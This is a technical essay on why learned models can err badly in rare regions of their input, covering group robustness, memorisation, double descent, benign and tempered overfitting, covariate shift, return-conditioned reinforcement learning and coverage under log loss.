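Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO brings no improvement unless something stops the network from fitting the data perfectly. This holds for CelebA and nearly holds for MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points even with standard settings. Stopping early helped group DRO on all three datasets, though it lowered average accuracy by one to four points compared with standard settings. A strong L2 penalty had a similar effect on the two image datasets but not on MultiNLI.

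Early stopping made ordinary training much worse on the rare image groups. A network that cannot fit every training example makes its largest errors where examples are few, as the line fitted to x²/4 did. Each group's weight in the loss then affects the fit again, and a rare group has a small weight by default.

### Does a larger model do worse on rare groups?

A second study, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), gave every group equal total weight and varied the size of the model. On CelebA, the smallest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, and networks large enough to fit every training example had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had an error of 26.6%, and no model that fit every training example had an error below 42.4%. The average error fell as model size increased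 on both datasets.

The paper's explanation is that large models tend to learn solutions that require them to memorise few examples. In one of its simulations, the spurious pattern fails for 300 of 3,000 examples, so a model that uses the pattern has to memorise those 300. The genuine features are noisier, and a model that relied on them alone would misclassify about 16% of all examples, so it would have to memorise roughly 480. Large models learned to use the spurious pattern, and their worst-group error was about 55%. When the groups were equal in size, using the pattern would have required memorising 1,500 examples, and larger models then did better on the worst group.

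This also explains why discarding data works when weighting does not. Weights don't change how many examples the model has to memorise, but removing common examples does. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training data, with groups of equal size. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained on all the data with weights, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%.

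In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, however, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that larger models never did clearly worse on the worst group. They varied the width and depth of several kinds of image and language models, on the same three datasets plus a second CelebA task. On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pre-trained models did better than smaller ones, while larger models trained from scratch did about as well as smaller ones.

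The two results are compatible because Pham and colleagues trained without group weights. Sagawa and colleagues also found that models trained this way do badly on the worst group at every size. The harm they reported is that large models lose the benefit that weighting gives small ones, and models trained without weights never have that benefit. Pre-training also seems to matter, perhaps because it makes the genuine features easier to use.

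Later work mostly supports this reading. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) fine-tuned pre-trained models on class-balanced data and found that larger models often had better worst-group accuracy. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large comparison in which reweighting did no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. That comparison suggested that earlier studies had not tuned ordinary training enough. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) models the early phase of training, when weights do have an effect, but so far only for squared error and only on the training data.

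### When fitting rare examples helps

Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that fitting a rare example exactly can also be the best available choice. In his definition, a learning algorithm memorises an example's label if the model predicts that label when trained on the full dataset but would be unlikely to predict it if the example were missing. He argues that when data have a long tail, the main obstacle to accuracy is having too few examples of rare kinds, and that a learner may have to memorise the labels of those examples to come close to the lowest possible error.

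With α = 1, Hutter's table of items fails on about 0.07% of inputs after a million examples. The items it has seen exactly once account for another 0.035% of the probability. A learner that didn't memorise items it had seen only once would fail on those too, making its error 50% higher. With α = 0.1, the items seen once account for about 3% of the probability.

The argument concerns the error rate, and using log loss instead can lead to the opposite conclusion. A table that copies the answer of a single correctly recorded example from the rare context has an infinite log loss, as before. But it answers the next such question correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, which is much better than guessing.

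*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that during training a mislabelled example is statistically indistinguishable from a useful example of a rare kind. Memorising both is worthwhile if most labels are right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising both may do harm if many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features.

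### Single-pass and repeated training

Pre-training of large language models has mostly avoided interpolation, because the model trains on most of its text only once, rather than repeatedly until it fits the text exactly. If each text is an independent draw, the model's loss on it just before the update is an unbiased estimate of the population loss, and on average the update follows the slope of the population loss. By the scaling law of Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's loss is about 2 nats per token, far above zero. The small weight of a rare region therefore matters again, and the bound E/δ describes this case better than interpolation does.

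Training repeatedly on a mislabelled example can move the model far from the true probability. Suppose the true probability of "yes" in the rare context is 0.9, and the table of log-odds starts by giving it 0.5. Each pass over the mislabelled "no" updates the table by one gradient step with learning rate 1. The probability of "yes" falls to 0.38 after one pass, 0.20 after four and about 0.01 after a hundred.

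Developers have a growing incentive to repeat data. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), web text grows roughly linearly, while the compute available for training grows exponentially. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, in which up to four passes over the same data were almost as good as new data, and further passes quickly lost their value. With still more repetition, the loss on held-out text starts to rise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this in a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens. Making the model ten times larger, with the number of passes tuned for each size, lowered the loss by less than 0.1.

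The training objective also affects how soon overfitting begins. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that diffusion language models, which learn to reconstruct corrupted text, withstand repeated training data much better than models that predict the next token.

All of these results are averages over held-out text. Four passes may barely worsen the average and still do harm in a rare region, where few other documents can offset a single wrong one. The harm may also be uneven across subjects. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* lists non-English text, high-quality code, mathematics and medical data as especially scarce. If developers repeat these sources more often than the rest, a model will start to memorise their errors first.

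## Double descent and the choice among models with zero training loss

The commenter also raised double descent as a complication. A network that fitted all ten answers in the rare context could still treat new questions in at least three ways. Similarly, a large network can fit its training data on common inputs exactly in many ways that give different answers on new inputs. Its error on new data therefore depends on which exact fit training reaches.

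### The curve

Statistics textbooks describe a U-shaped curve of test error, the error on new data, against model size. Small models miss real patterns, large models fit noise, and the error is lowest in between. In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) extended the curve past the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which a model can just fit every training example. They trained models on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. Each model computed random features of the image and learned only their weights. The test error followed the usual U, then peaked at 10,000 features, one per training image, where the model could not classify new digits. With more features, the error fell again, below the bottom of the U.

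The threshold is higher for a model with several outputs. Belkin and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 4,000 digits in ten classes, and the networks reached the threshold at about 40,000 parameters (roughly 50 hidden units), which is the number of examples times the number of classes. By the same rule, a network would need about a billion parameters to fit ImageNet, which has around a million photographs in a thousand classes.

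In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in modern networks. In one experiment they trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, at many widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They gave 15% of the training images a random wrong label and trained for 4,000 passes over the data. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose near the width at which the network could just fit all the training labels, and then fell again.

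Double descent can also occur over training time. A large network's test error may fall, rise while the network barely fits the training data, and fall again if training continues. More data can even increase test error, because a larger sample takes a larger model to fit, so a model that fits a small sample easily may barely fit a larger one. For some sizes of a translation model, training on 18,000 examples gave a worse test loss than training on 4,000.

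Nakkiran and colleagues explain all three effects with one quantity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. They expect trouble when this number is close to the number of training examples. The hypothesis is informal because they chose the tolerance for "almost no error" by rule of thumb and cannot yet predict how wide the troublesome range is. The peak in test error was strongest when some labels were wrong. With clean labels, the ResNets had a plateau on CIFAR-10 but still a peak on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. In most settings the peak disappeared if training stopped at the best moment.

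The second descent does not always continue. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* reports that when label noise is high enough relative to the sample size, test loss rises again in very wide networks, so an intermediate width is best.

### How to count parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that part of double descent comes from what is measured on the horizontal axis. They re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments with methods other than neural networks. One of these used decision trees, which sort inputs into groups called leaves and predict the average outcome in each. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree. Once the tree could grow no further, they averaged more and more trees. They plotted the total number of leaves on the horizontal axis throughout.

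When Curth and colleagues varied the numbers of leaves and trees separately, adding leaves gave a U-shaped or L-shaped error curve, while adding trees only ever lowered the error. The second descent began exactly where the experimenters had switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier. Linear regression contains a similar, less visible switch. Up to the threshold, each new feature adds a number to fit. Beyond it, the model still fits only as many numbers as there are examples, and further features only improve the combinations of features that it fits.

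Curth and colleagues therefore propose a different count. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Noise of variance σ² in the outcomes gives the prediction for input x a variance of σ² × ‖s(x)‖², where ‖s(x)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The *effective number of parameters* on a set of inputs is the average of ‖s(x)‖² over the set, times the number of training examples n. A method that averages the k nearest examples has n/k effective parameters. When they plotted test error against the effective number of parameters on new inputs, the curves became U-shaped again. They left open whether the same holds for deep networks.

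*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also says that double descent is not unique to deep learning, and traces it to work by Manfred Opper about three decades before Belkin and colleagues. It adds that larger models in the second descent can be more compressible, so a model with more parameters may be simpler than one with fewer.

### Least squares with more parameters than examples

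Linear regression's version of the curve has an exact formula. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, consider n examples with p features each. In the simplest case, the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one. The outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ², and r² is the sum of the squared true weights. Let γ = p/n.

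If γ is below 1, there is one least-squares fit. If γ is above 1, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data exactly, and Hastie and colleagues study the *minimum-norm* solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Gradient descent reaches this solution if it starts with all weights at zero. As n and p grow in proportion, the excess error approaches

σ²γ / (1 − γ) for γ < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) for γ > 1.

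In the second formula, the first term is the part of the signal the model misses, and the second is the effect of the noise it has fitted. The table gives the values for r² = σ² = 1. Its last column is for *ridge regression* with the best possible penalty. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squared weights and does not fit the data exactly.

| γ | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Total excess error | Best ridge regression |
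|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

In this example, no model above the threshold has a lower excess error than the 1.0 from always predicting zero. The error falls after the peak because the fitted weights shrink. The sum of their squares drops from 10.9 at γ = 1.1 to 0.21 at γ = 10, compared with 1 for the true weights, so the model gradually approaches one that always predicts zero. With a stronger signal, r² = 5, the second descent brings the error down to about 3.5 at γ = 1.8, below the 5 from predicting zero, before it rises again. This last rise requires a strong signal, so it does not explain the last rise in wide networks, which requires strong noise.

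The three models above the threshold all have a training loss of zero, but their excess errors are 10.1, 1.5 and 1.01. Ridge regression has a higher training loss than any of them but a lower error on new data. The training loss therefore cannot explain the second descent, which results from the preference for small weights and the wider choice of exact fits in a larger model.

Whether this preference helps depends on the data. Hastie and colleagues also analyse features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden quantities, which determine the outcome. Each new feature adds information about the hidden quantities, and for natural choices of the settings the error keeps falling as γ increases beyond 1. Belkin and colleagues fitted two curves through the same ten points. The curve with 40 random features had a norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights, suitably scaled) of about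 695. The curve with 4,000 features had a norm of about 159 and was much smoother between the points.

The small-weights explanation is less certain for neural networks. Their training usually has no explicit rule that favours small weights, and Nakkiran and colleagues describe the mechanism of double descent in deep networks as an open question. Small weights also explain the effect of model size more naturally than the effect of training time. To explain the latter, the network would have to fit the noise in a harmful way early in training and later refit it in a harmless way.

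### Directions that the data do not contain

The minimum-norm rule also determines how a model uses features that never vary in the training data. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is zero in every training example. The data fix w₁ at 3, but every value of w₂ gives the same training loss. The minimum-norm solution sets w₂ to zero, so it predicts 3 for the input (1, 1). If the true value of w₂ is 5, the correct output is 8.

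Gradient descent gives the same result only if w₂ starts at zero. If w₂ starts at 7, it stays at 7, because its feature is always zero in the training data and so its gradient is always zero. The model then predicts 10 for the same input. So the prediction in this region of probability zero depends on the initial value of w₂.

If there are more features than examples, the training data always misses some directions (combinations of features), even if every feature varies. The n training inputs span at most n of the p dimensions. The minimum-norm weights lie within that span, so the part of a new input outside it has no effect on the prediction. This causes the missed signal in the table. At γ = 10, nine tenths of the signal lies outside the span on average.

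Giving unfamiliar features no effect on the output is a reasonable default if most of them are irrelevant, but it is dangerous if one of them is a warning light that never came on during training.

### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is *benign* if a model fits noisy training outcomes exactly and its excess error on new data still approaches zero as the sample grows. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for the minimum-norm solution. Fitting the noise does little harm if the model can spread it over very many directions in which inputs hardly vary.

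For example, a model could be trained on 100 examples, each with one main feature and 10,000 minor features. The main feature has variance 1 and a true weight of 1. The minor features are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 0.0001, and have no true effect on the outcome. The noise in the outcomes has variance 1. Each example's minor features form a nearly unique pattern, so the model can use them to reproduce that example's noise with little effect on its predictions for the others.

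The weight on the main feature is about 0.99, give or take 0.1, which contributes about 0.01 to the excess error. The weights on the minor features are fitted noise. As a vector they have a length of about 10, while the minor features of a typical input have a length of about 1. But in 10,000 dimensions two unrelated directions are almost at right angles, so the minor features shift a typical prediction by only about 10/√10,000, or 0.1, which contributes another 0.01. The total excess error is 0.02, compared with 0.01 for a regression on the main feature alone and 1 for predicting zero.

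Bartlett and colleagues prove that in general the noise contributes an excess error of about

σ² × (k/n + n/R),

up to constant factors. Here k is the number of important directions, and R is the effective number of minor ones, which equals their actual number if they all have the same variance. In the example this is 1/100 + 100/10,000. For overfitting to be benign, there must be far fewer important directions than examples and far more minor ones. The variances must also have a small enough sum, or the model will miss too much of the signal.

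These conditions can be hard to meet. With infinitely many features and a fixed distribution, the variances have to decrease almost exactly as 1/k, just fast enough for their sum to stay finite. With a large but finite number of features, many more patterns of variances work. Bartlett and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to deep networks, even very wide ones that behave almost like linear models, because it assumes the features are combinations of independent components.

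According to *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022), the minimum-norm solution generally does not overfit benignly if the true relationship is not linear in the features. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends the theory to other measures of the size of the weights. It proves that overfitting can be benign for a wide family of these measures, but also that results for normally distributed data can differ greatly from those for other distributions. A result for one idealised distribution is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the inputs do not change between training and testing.

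### Inputs that expose the fitted noise

In the example with 10,000 minor features, the weights still contain the fitted noise, and it shows in the predictions for some inputs, most obviously the training inputs. There the minor features shift the prediction by about 1 because they reproduce the noise in the recorded outcome. If someone measures the outcome again for the same input, the noise will be different, and the prediction will be about as wrong as the first measurement was.

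An adversary can shift the prediction by 10, a hundred times as much as usual, by pointing the minor features in the same direction as the fitted weights while keeping their usual length of 1. The noise also has a larger effect if all the minor features are ten times their usual size, even when they point in no special direction, because the typical shift is then 1 instead of 0.1.

Under the training distribution, the minor features shift a prediction by 1 or more with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. The model is badly wrong in this rare region, although its total excess error is only 0.02. The bound E/δ allows an excess error of about 10²¹ there, so these large errors can't be detected from the low average.

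But the probability of an input is a poor guide to the error. Minor features with ten times their usual overall size are far less likely, with a probability of around 10⁻²⁰⁵⁰⁰⁰, yet the typical shift is still only 1. The error depends on how large the minor features are and how closely they align with the fitted weights. The preference for small weights keeps the error moderate in most directions, which the loss alone would not do.

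Curth and colleagues' count of effective parameters captures the difference, because it can be calculated for any set of inputs. The model has 10,001 parameters, but only about 2 effective ones on typical new inputs. It has 100 on its training inputs and about 101 on inputs with minor features ten times as large. A researcher who knows the training inputs can calculate the count for a rare region without labels from that region. However, the count measures only the model's sensitivity to noise, not the signal the model misses.

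### When the distribution shifts

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) generalize this kind of calculation in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*. They assume that overfitting is benign on the training distribution and that the new inputs vary along the same directions as the training inputs, but with different variances. Each direction's contribution to the error from noise is then multiplied by the ratio of its new variance to its old one.

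For the important directions, this gives the same sum of variance ratios, divided by n, as Ge and colleagues' formula for a correct linear model. The minor directions add a second sum, which is small on the training distribution but can grow without limit on others. In the example, the excess error is 0.02. Multiplying the variance of the minor features by 100 raises it to about 1.01, and removing those features lowers it to 0.01.

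A shift can thus make the error lower or higher than on the training distribution. Mallinar and colleagues call the first kind *beneficial* and the second *malignant*. They tested linear models that fitted the training data exactly on photographs, and found that blur was beneficial and added noise was malignant. That makes sense if the fine detail in a picture corresponds to the minor directions, since blur removes detail and noise adds to it. On some altered versions of CIFAR-10, the linear models were more accurate than on ordinary test pictures.

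Fully connected neural networks behaved similarly when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples. The experiments suggest that the result also holds when the new inputs vary along somewhat different directions from the training inputs. But the theory compares two distributions through their variances, while a rare region can consist of a few unusual inputs. For example, if the outcomes there follow a different rule, the model makes an additional error that no variance ratio measures.

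This means that a model of this kind might do better than usual on one rare kind of photograph, such as pictures taken through fog, and worse than usual on another, such as grainy pictures taken at night, even if each kind makes up one in a million training images.

### Tempered overfitting

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of overfitting by what happens as the sample grows. In benign overfitting the excess error disappears, in catastrophic overfitting the predictions become useless, and in tempered overfitting the excess error settles at a level in between that depends on the amount of label noise. In experiments on synthetic and natural data, deep networks of the kind used in practice often showed tempered rather than benign overfitting.

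A simple tempered method copies the label of the most similar training example. Suppose there are two classes and 15% of the training labels are wrong at random. With enough data, the most similar example almost always belongs to the same class as the new input, but its label is still wrong 15% of the time. The method therefore misclassifies 15% of new inputs, however large the sample becomes. A benign method would classify nearly all new inputs correctly, although it also fits every wrong training label.

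In the rare context, a network's overfitting is benign if it answers "no" only to the exact wording that was mislabelled, tempered if it copies the answer from the nearest training example, and catastrophic if it always answers "no".

Mallinar and colleagues attribute the lack of benign overfitting in ordinary networks to the low dimension of their inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the training set has 50,000 images, so the input has too few unimportant directions to absorb the noise. The network has many more parameters than examples, but that alone doesn't make its overfitting benign.

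The error from tempered overfitting is less predictable in a rare region than in a common one. If the copying method has thousands of examples from a region, about 15% of its answers there will be wrong. If it has only one example, it gives the same answer throughout the region, and that answer has a 15% chance of being wrong. The expected error is 15% in both cases, but with one example per region, the method is always right in most regions and always wrong in the rest, which an average over regions doesn't show.

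### What double descent changes in the original argument

The bound E/δ holds for any model, however it was trained, so it still applies under double descent. The second descent lowers the total excess E, and the bound falls in proportion. In the least-squares table, E falls by a factor of ten between γ = 1.1 and γ = 10, but the bound would still be useless in the rare context. Average performance can also improve while performance on a rare group gets worse, as happened with Sagawa and colleagues' large image classifiers trained with group weights.

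Double descent weakens the commenter's claim that predictions on common inputs must be about right. The minimum-norm models in the table are optimal on their samples and as flexible as linear models can be, and the samples can be as large as we like. Yet on ordinary inputs these models do no better than predicting zero. The claim fails because the number of features grows with the sample, so no input has many close neighbours. Even common inputs are like rare ones in this respect, and a zero training loss does little to constrain the predictions on either.

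In practice, people check a model on new data instead of relying on its training loss. Low error on that data is good evidence that training has selected an exact fit that works on common inputs. It does not show how the model behaves on the ten-standard-deviation inputs in the benign example, because no test set of realistic size would contain one. The main point of the argument therefore holds, as the commenter thought, as long as "optimal loss" means the population loss.

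These results mostly don't cover language models during pre-training. Chinchilla, for example, would have a γ of 0.05, far below the threshold. Fine-tuning can put a model far above it. When a model with 70 billion parameters makes many passes over 10,000 examples, a great many parameter settings fit those examples equally well. Which one training reaches depends on the starting point, as it did for the weight that began at 7 and stayed there. Where the fine-tuning examples provide no slope, the model stays as pre-training left it.

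## Conditioning a learned distribution on an unlikely event

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Davis notes that image generators don't forget that faces have nostrils, although a programmer who wrote the rules by hand might. A commenter replied that asking for another face only draws one more sample from a distribution with plenty of examples, so nobody would expect strange edge cases. The commenter made an exception for *conditional sampling* on an extremely unlikely property, which means keeping only the samples that have that property.

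### Sampling or searching

Suppose a model learns a joint distribution over runs of a video game and the rewards they earned. Sampling from this distribution conditional on a very high reward gives a run in which the game is played well. The reader concluded that conditional sampling is, in theory, equivalent to optimisation.

The commenter doubted this. Decision transformers, which work this way, have some success in practice. But the loss does not constrain the model's output when someone conditions on an event outside the training distribution, so their success must depend mainly on an architecture that happens to generalise well.

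The reader answered with an example in which only one run in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) earns a reward above 7, and a model learns from a million random runs. Such odds are easy to reach in a video game. If a player has to press the right one of four buttons 166 times in a row to beat the first boss, random pressing succeeds about once in a googol attempts. The chance that the million runs include a success is about 10⁻⁹⁴. The reader then asked whether a run with a reward of 30 is out of distribution. It belongs to the distribution the model was supposed to learn, but every run the model learned from had a reward of 7 or less.

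The simplest way to sample conditionally is to draw runs until one meets the condition, which here takes a googol draws on average. A model that had learned the distribution exactly could produce the same result without repeated draws, which is why the reader called this optimisation. Successful runs keep their relative probabilities, so it is not quite maximisation. If higher rewards are increasingly rare, a request for more than 7 mostly produces runs that barely exceed 7.

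The reader thought that conditional sampling would work in theory but not in practice, while the commenter thought that it partly works in practice but has no theoretical guarantee. As the commenter pointed out, they distinguished theory from practice differently. By "theory", the reader meant the case where the model has already learned the distribution, while the commenter meant what we can prove about a model fitted to a finite sample. The reader is right at the exact optimum, where the model must learn the right distribution even within a region of probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Both agree that a million samples would provide no information about successful runs.

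### What a small divergence implies after conditioning

Between these two cases lies a model that is close to the true distribution but not equal to it. Let P be the true distribution over complete outputs, Q the model's distribution, and A a set of outputs with probability δ under P and q under Q. P_A is P conditioned on A, which means that it sets the probability of everything outside A to zero and divides the rest by δ. Q_A is the same for Q, with q in place of δ. For any output y in A,

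ln [ P(y) / Q(y) ] = ln (δ/q) + ln [ P_A(y) / Q_A(y) ].

The same split works for outputs outside A, with 1 − δ and 1 − q. Averaging over P gives

KL(P ‖ Q) = KL(δ ‖ q) + δ × KL(P_A ‖ Q_A) + (1 − δ) × KL(P_rest ‖ Q_rest),

where KL(δ ‖ q) is the divergence for the yes-or-no question of whether the output lies in A. No term can be negative, so

P(A) × KL(P_A ‖ Q_A) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q).

This is the bound E/δ for a model that generates whole outputs. In the googol example, a total divergence of 0.01 nats allows a divergence of up to 10⁹⁸ nats after conditioning. Guaranteeing at most 0.1 nats after conditioning would require a total divergence of at most 10⁻¹⁰¹ nats.

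A much smaller error is enough to ruin the result. Suppose the model gives genuine high-reward runs exactly their true probability, but once in 10¹² samples it produces an ordinary run with a false reward of 30. This raises the loss by about 10⁻¹² nats, far too little to measure. But among the samples with a reward above 7, only one in 10⁸⁸ is genuine, so conditioning on a high reward will almost always produce random button presses labelled with a reward of 30.

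The data can cause the same problem. If the game records a false reward of 30 once in 10¹² runs, nearly all the high rewards in the true distribution are recording errors. Even a model at the exact optimum would reproduce those errors, and conditional sampling would not find good play.

### Asking for a high return

*Offline reinforcement learning* trains a system to act from a fixed record of past behaviour. In one version, the model learns to predict which action the recorded player took, given the situation and the *return*, the total reward the player went on to earn. The user then requests a high return and takes the actions the model predicts. Decision transformers do this with the type of network used in language models. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) describes the requested return as an adjustable target that guides the choice of actions.

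Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, studied when this method finds the best behaviour. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the probability of action a in state s, given a requested return g, is

β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where β is the recorded player's behaviour. The formula favours actions that often preceded the requested return. If the player chose an action 10% of the time and then reached the return in half of those cases, while the alternative reached it in only 1% of cases, the model chooses the first action with probability 0.85.

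Even this ideal model can choose badly if the outcome depends on luck. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the only possible returns are 0 and 1. Suppose a good action succeeds 99% of the time but the recorded player chose it only 1% of the time, while a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and the player chose it the other 99%. Half of all recorded successes then followed the bad action. A model conditioned on success therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, although always choosing the good action would succeed in 99%. Conditioning on success also selects for good luck, which a player can't control, so it is equivalent to optimisation only under a further assumption, even if the model has learned the distribution perfectly.

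Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee for worlds that are nearly deterministic. Let ε be the largest chance that a step turns out differently from its usual result, H the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and α the smallest probability, over all starting states, that the recorded player earned the requested return. If the request falls at each step by the reward just earned, the average return falls short of the request by at most

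ε × (1/α + 2) × H².

In a deterministic world ε is zero, so the shortfall is zero for any positive α. This matches the result for the exact optimum. With a little randomness, the bound on the shortfall depends on how rare the requested return is. For ε = 0.001 and ten steps, the shortfall is at most 0.4 if half of the recorded runs earned the requested return. If only one in a hundred did, the bound is 10.2, which is useless because the highest possible return is 10.

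A second theorem covers imperfect learning. If the model's excess log loss on the recorded actions is L, its average return is below that of the ideal model by at most

(C/α) × H² × √(2L),

where α must now hold in every state for the return requested there, and C limits how much more often the ideal model visits any state than the recorded player did. With ten steps, C = 1 and α = 10⁻⁶, a guarantee of losing at most one point of return requires an excess loss below 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ nats. The version for finite samples shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of runs, so a return that is ten times rarer needs ten thousand times as much data for the same guarantee.

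These are upper limits, and a real task may need less data. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a simple deterministic game where the data needed does grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. The first move leads to a good or a bad branch. Rewarded actions in the good branch earn 1 point, but the recorded player takes them with a probability of only 0.1. In the bad branch they earn half a point, and the player takes them half the time. A return of 3 requires three rewarded actions in the good branch, with probability 0.001, or six in the bad one, with probability 0.016. A request for 3 therefore leads the model into the bad branch 94% of the time. Only a request above H/2, which the bad branch can't satisfy, favours the good branch, and the recorded player earned such a return with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2), or one in ten billion for a game of twenty steps.

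Methods based on *dynamic programming* avoid this problem by estimating the value of individual steps and combining these estimates. They need examples of each useful step, but not of a complete successful run. Return-conditioned learning generally can't join pieces of different runs this way, even with unlimited data.

### Prompts that no training image matches

Davis replied to the reader that optimists say conditional sampling works very well in practice. He posted a picture that he said could not have been in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. He agreed with the reader that this success might be weak evidence about more powerful systems, but he thought few people would have predicted it in 2004. The reader was less surprised, because simpler statistical methods were already useful by then.

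The training loss can't explain why such a picture turns out well, because a prompt missing from the data has no weight in the loss. But a new prompt can consist of familiar parts. Suppose a model learns from 100,000 pictures, each showing one of a thousand objects in one of a thousand settings, chosen at random. About 90% of the million combinations never appear, yet each object and each setting appears in about a hundred pictures. A table with one entry per combination could draw anything for a missing one, whereas a model that learns objects and settings separately has about a hundred examples of each part it needs.

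Here the loss constrains how the model draws the parts, and the model's inductive bias determines how it combines them. This works if the parts combine in the usual way, but may fail if they interact, for example if the setting is a hall of mirrors and the model has never drawn that object's reflection. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make a similar point about returns. If the family of models is small and suitably structured, a model can learn something about high returns from runs with low ones.

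The video game is a harder case. If no recorded run gets past the first boss, the data contain no pictures of the next level or examples of its rules. A model could still do well there if the level reused earlier rules, but the data would not show whether the rules are the same.

### Rare outputs under log loss

A model can also produce an unlikely event unprompted and then condition on it. One reader of Davis's essay mentioned the International Obfuscated C Code Contest, whose entries are deliberately confusing programs. A language model trained on such code assigns a small probability to starting a hidden backdoor in a program. Once the program contains the start of one, the model assigns a fairly high probability to the rest.

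The log loss penalizes overestimates and underestimates of a rare output's probability differently. The table shows the excess log loss for an event with a true probability of 10⁻⁹.

| Model's probability | Excess log loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| 10⁻¹² | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0 | infinite |

A model that produces the event a thousand times too often has about twenty times the excess loss of one that produces it 10²¹ times too rarely. An overestimate takes probability away from everything else, which adds roughly the probability that the model gives the event to the loss. An underestimate adds to the loss only when the event occurs, and the addition grows only with the logarithm of the error. Both effects on the average loss are tiny. A total excess of 0.01 nats would allow about 1% of a model's samples to be something that never occurs in the data.

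The infinite value matters less in practice because language models normally give every token a positive probability, which keeps their loss finite. The loss can still be very large on a response to which the model gives almost no probability, so a few responses that hardly ever occur can make the population loss enormous.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that such responses do not dominate. The *coverage profile* of a model at level N is

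Cov_N = probability that P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ≥ N,

where the prompt x comes from the distribution of prompts and the response y from the data distribution P. It is the share of true responses that the model makes at least N times too unlikely, so lower values are better. For the event in the table, a model probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a model probability of zero both add only 10⁻⁹ to the profile at N = 1,000. An overestimate adds nothing directly.

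The measure is useful for *best-of-N sampling*, in which a model generates N responses and a scoring rule picks the best one. If a correct response has a probability of one in a thousand, roughly a thousand attempts will usually find it, but no realistic number of attempts will help if the probability is 10⁻³⁰. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to succeed. They suggest that some form of coverage is also necessary for reinforcement learning after pre-training, though this is less well understood.

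A small KL divergence implies good coverage. Let X = ln [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ] for a response drawn from P. The average of X is the KL divergence, and the average of e^(−X), which equals Q/P, is at most 1. The average of X − 1 + e^(−X) is therefore at most the KL divergence. This expression is never negative, and it is at least ln N − 1 whenever X is at least ln N. So for N above e,

Cov_N ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) / ln(N/e).

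With a divergence of 2 nats, at most 34% of responses can be a thousand times too unlikely, and at most 16% can be a million times too unlikely.

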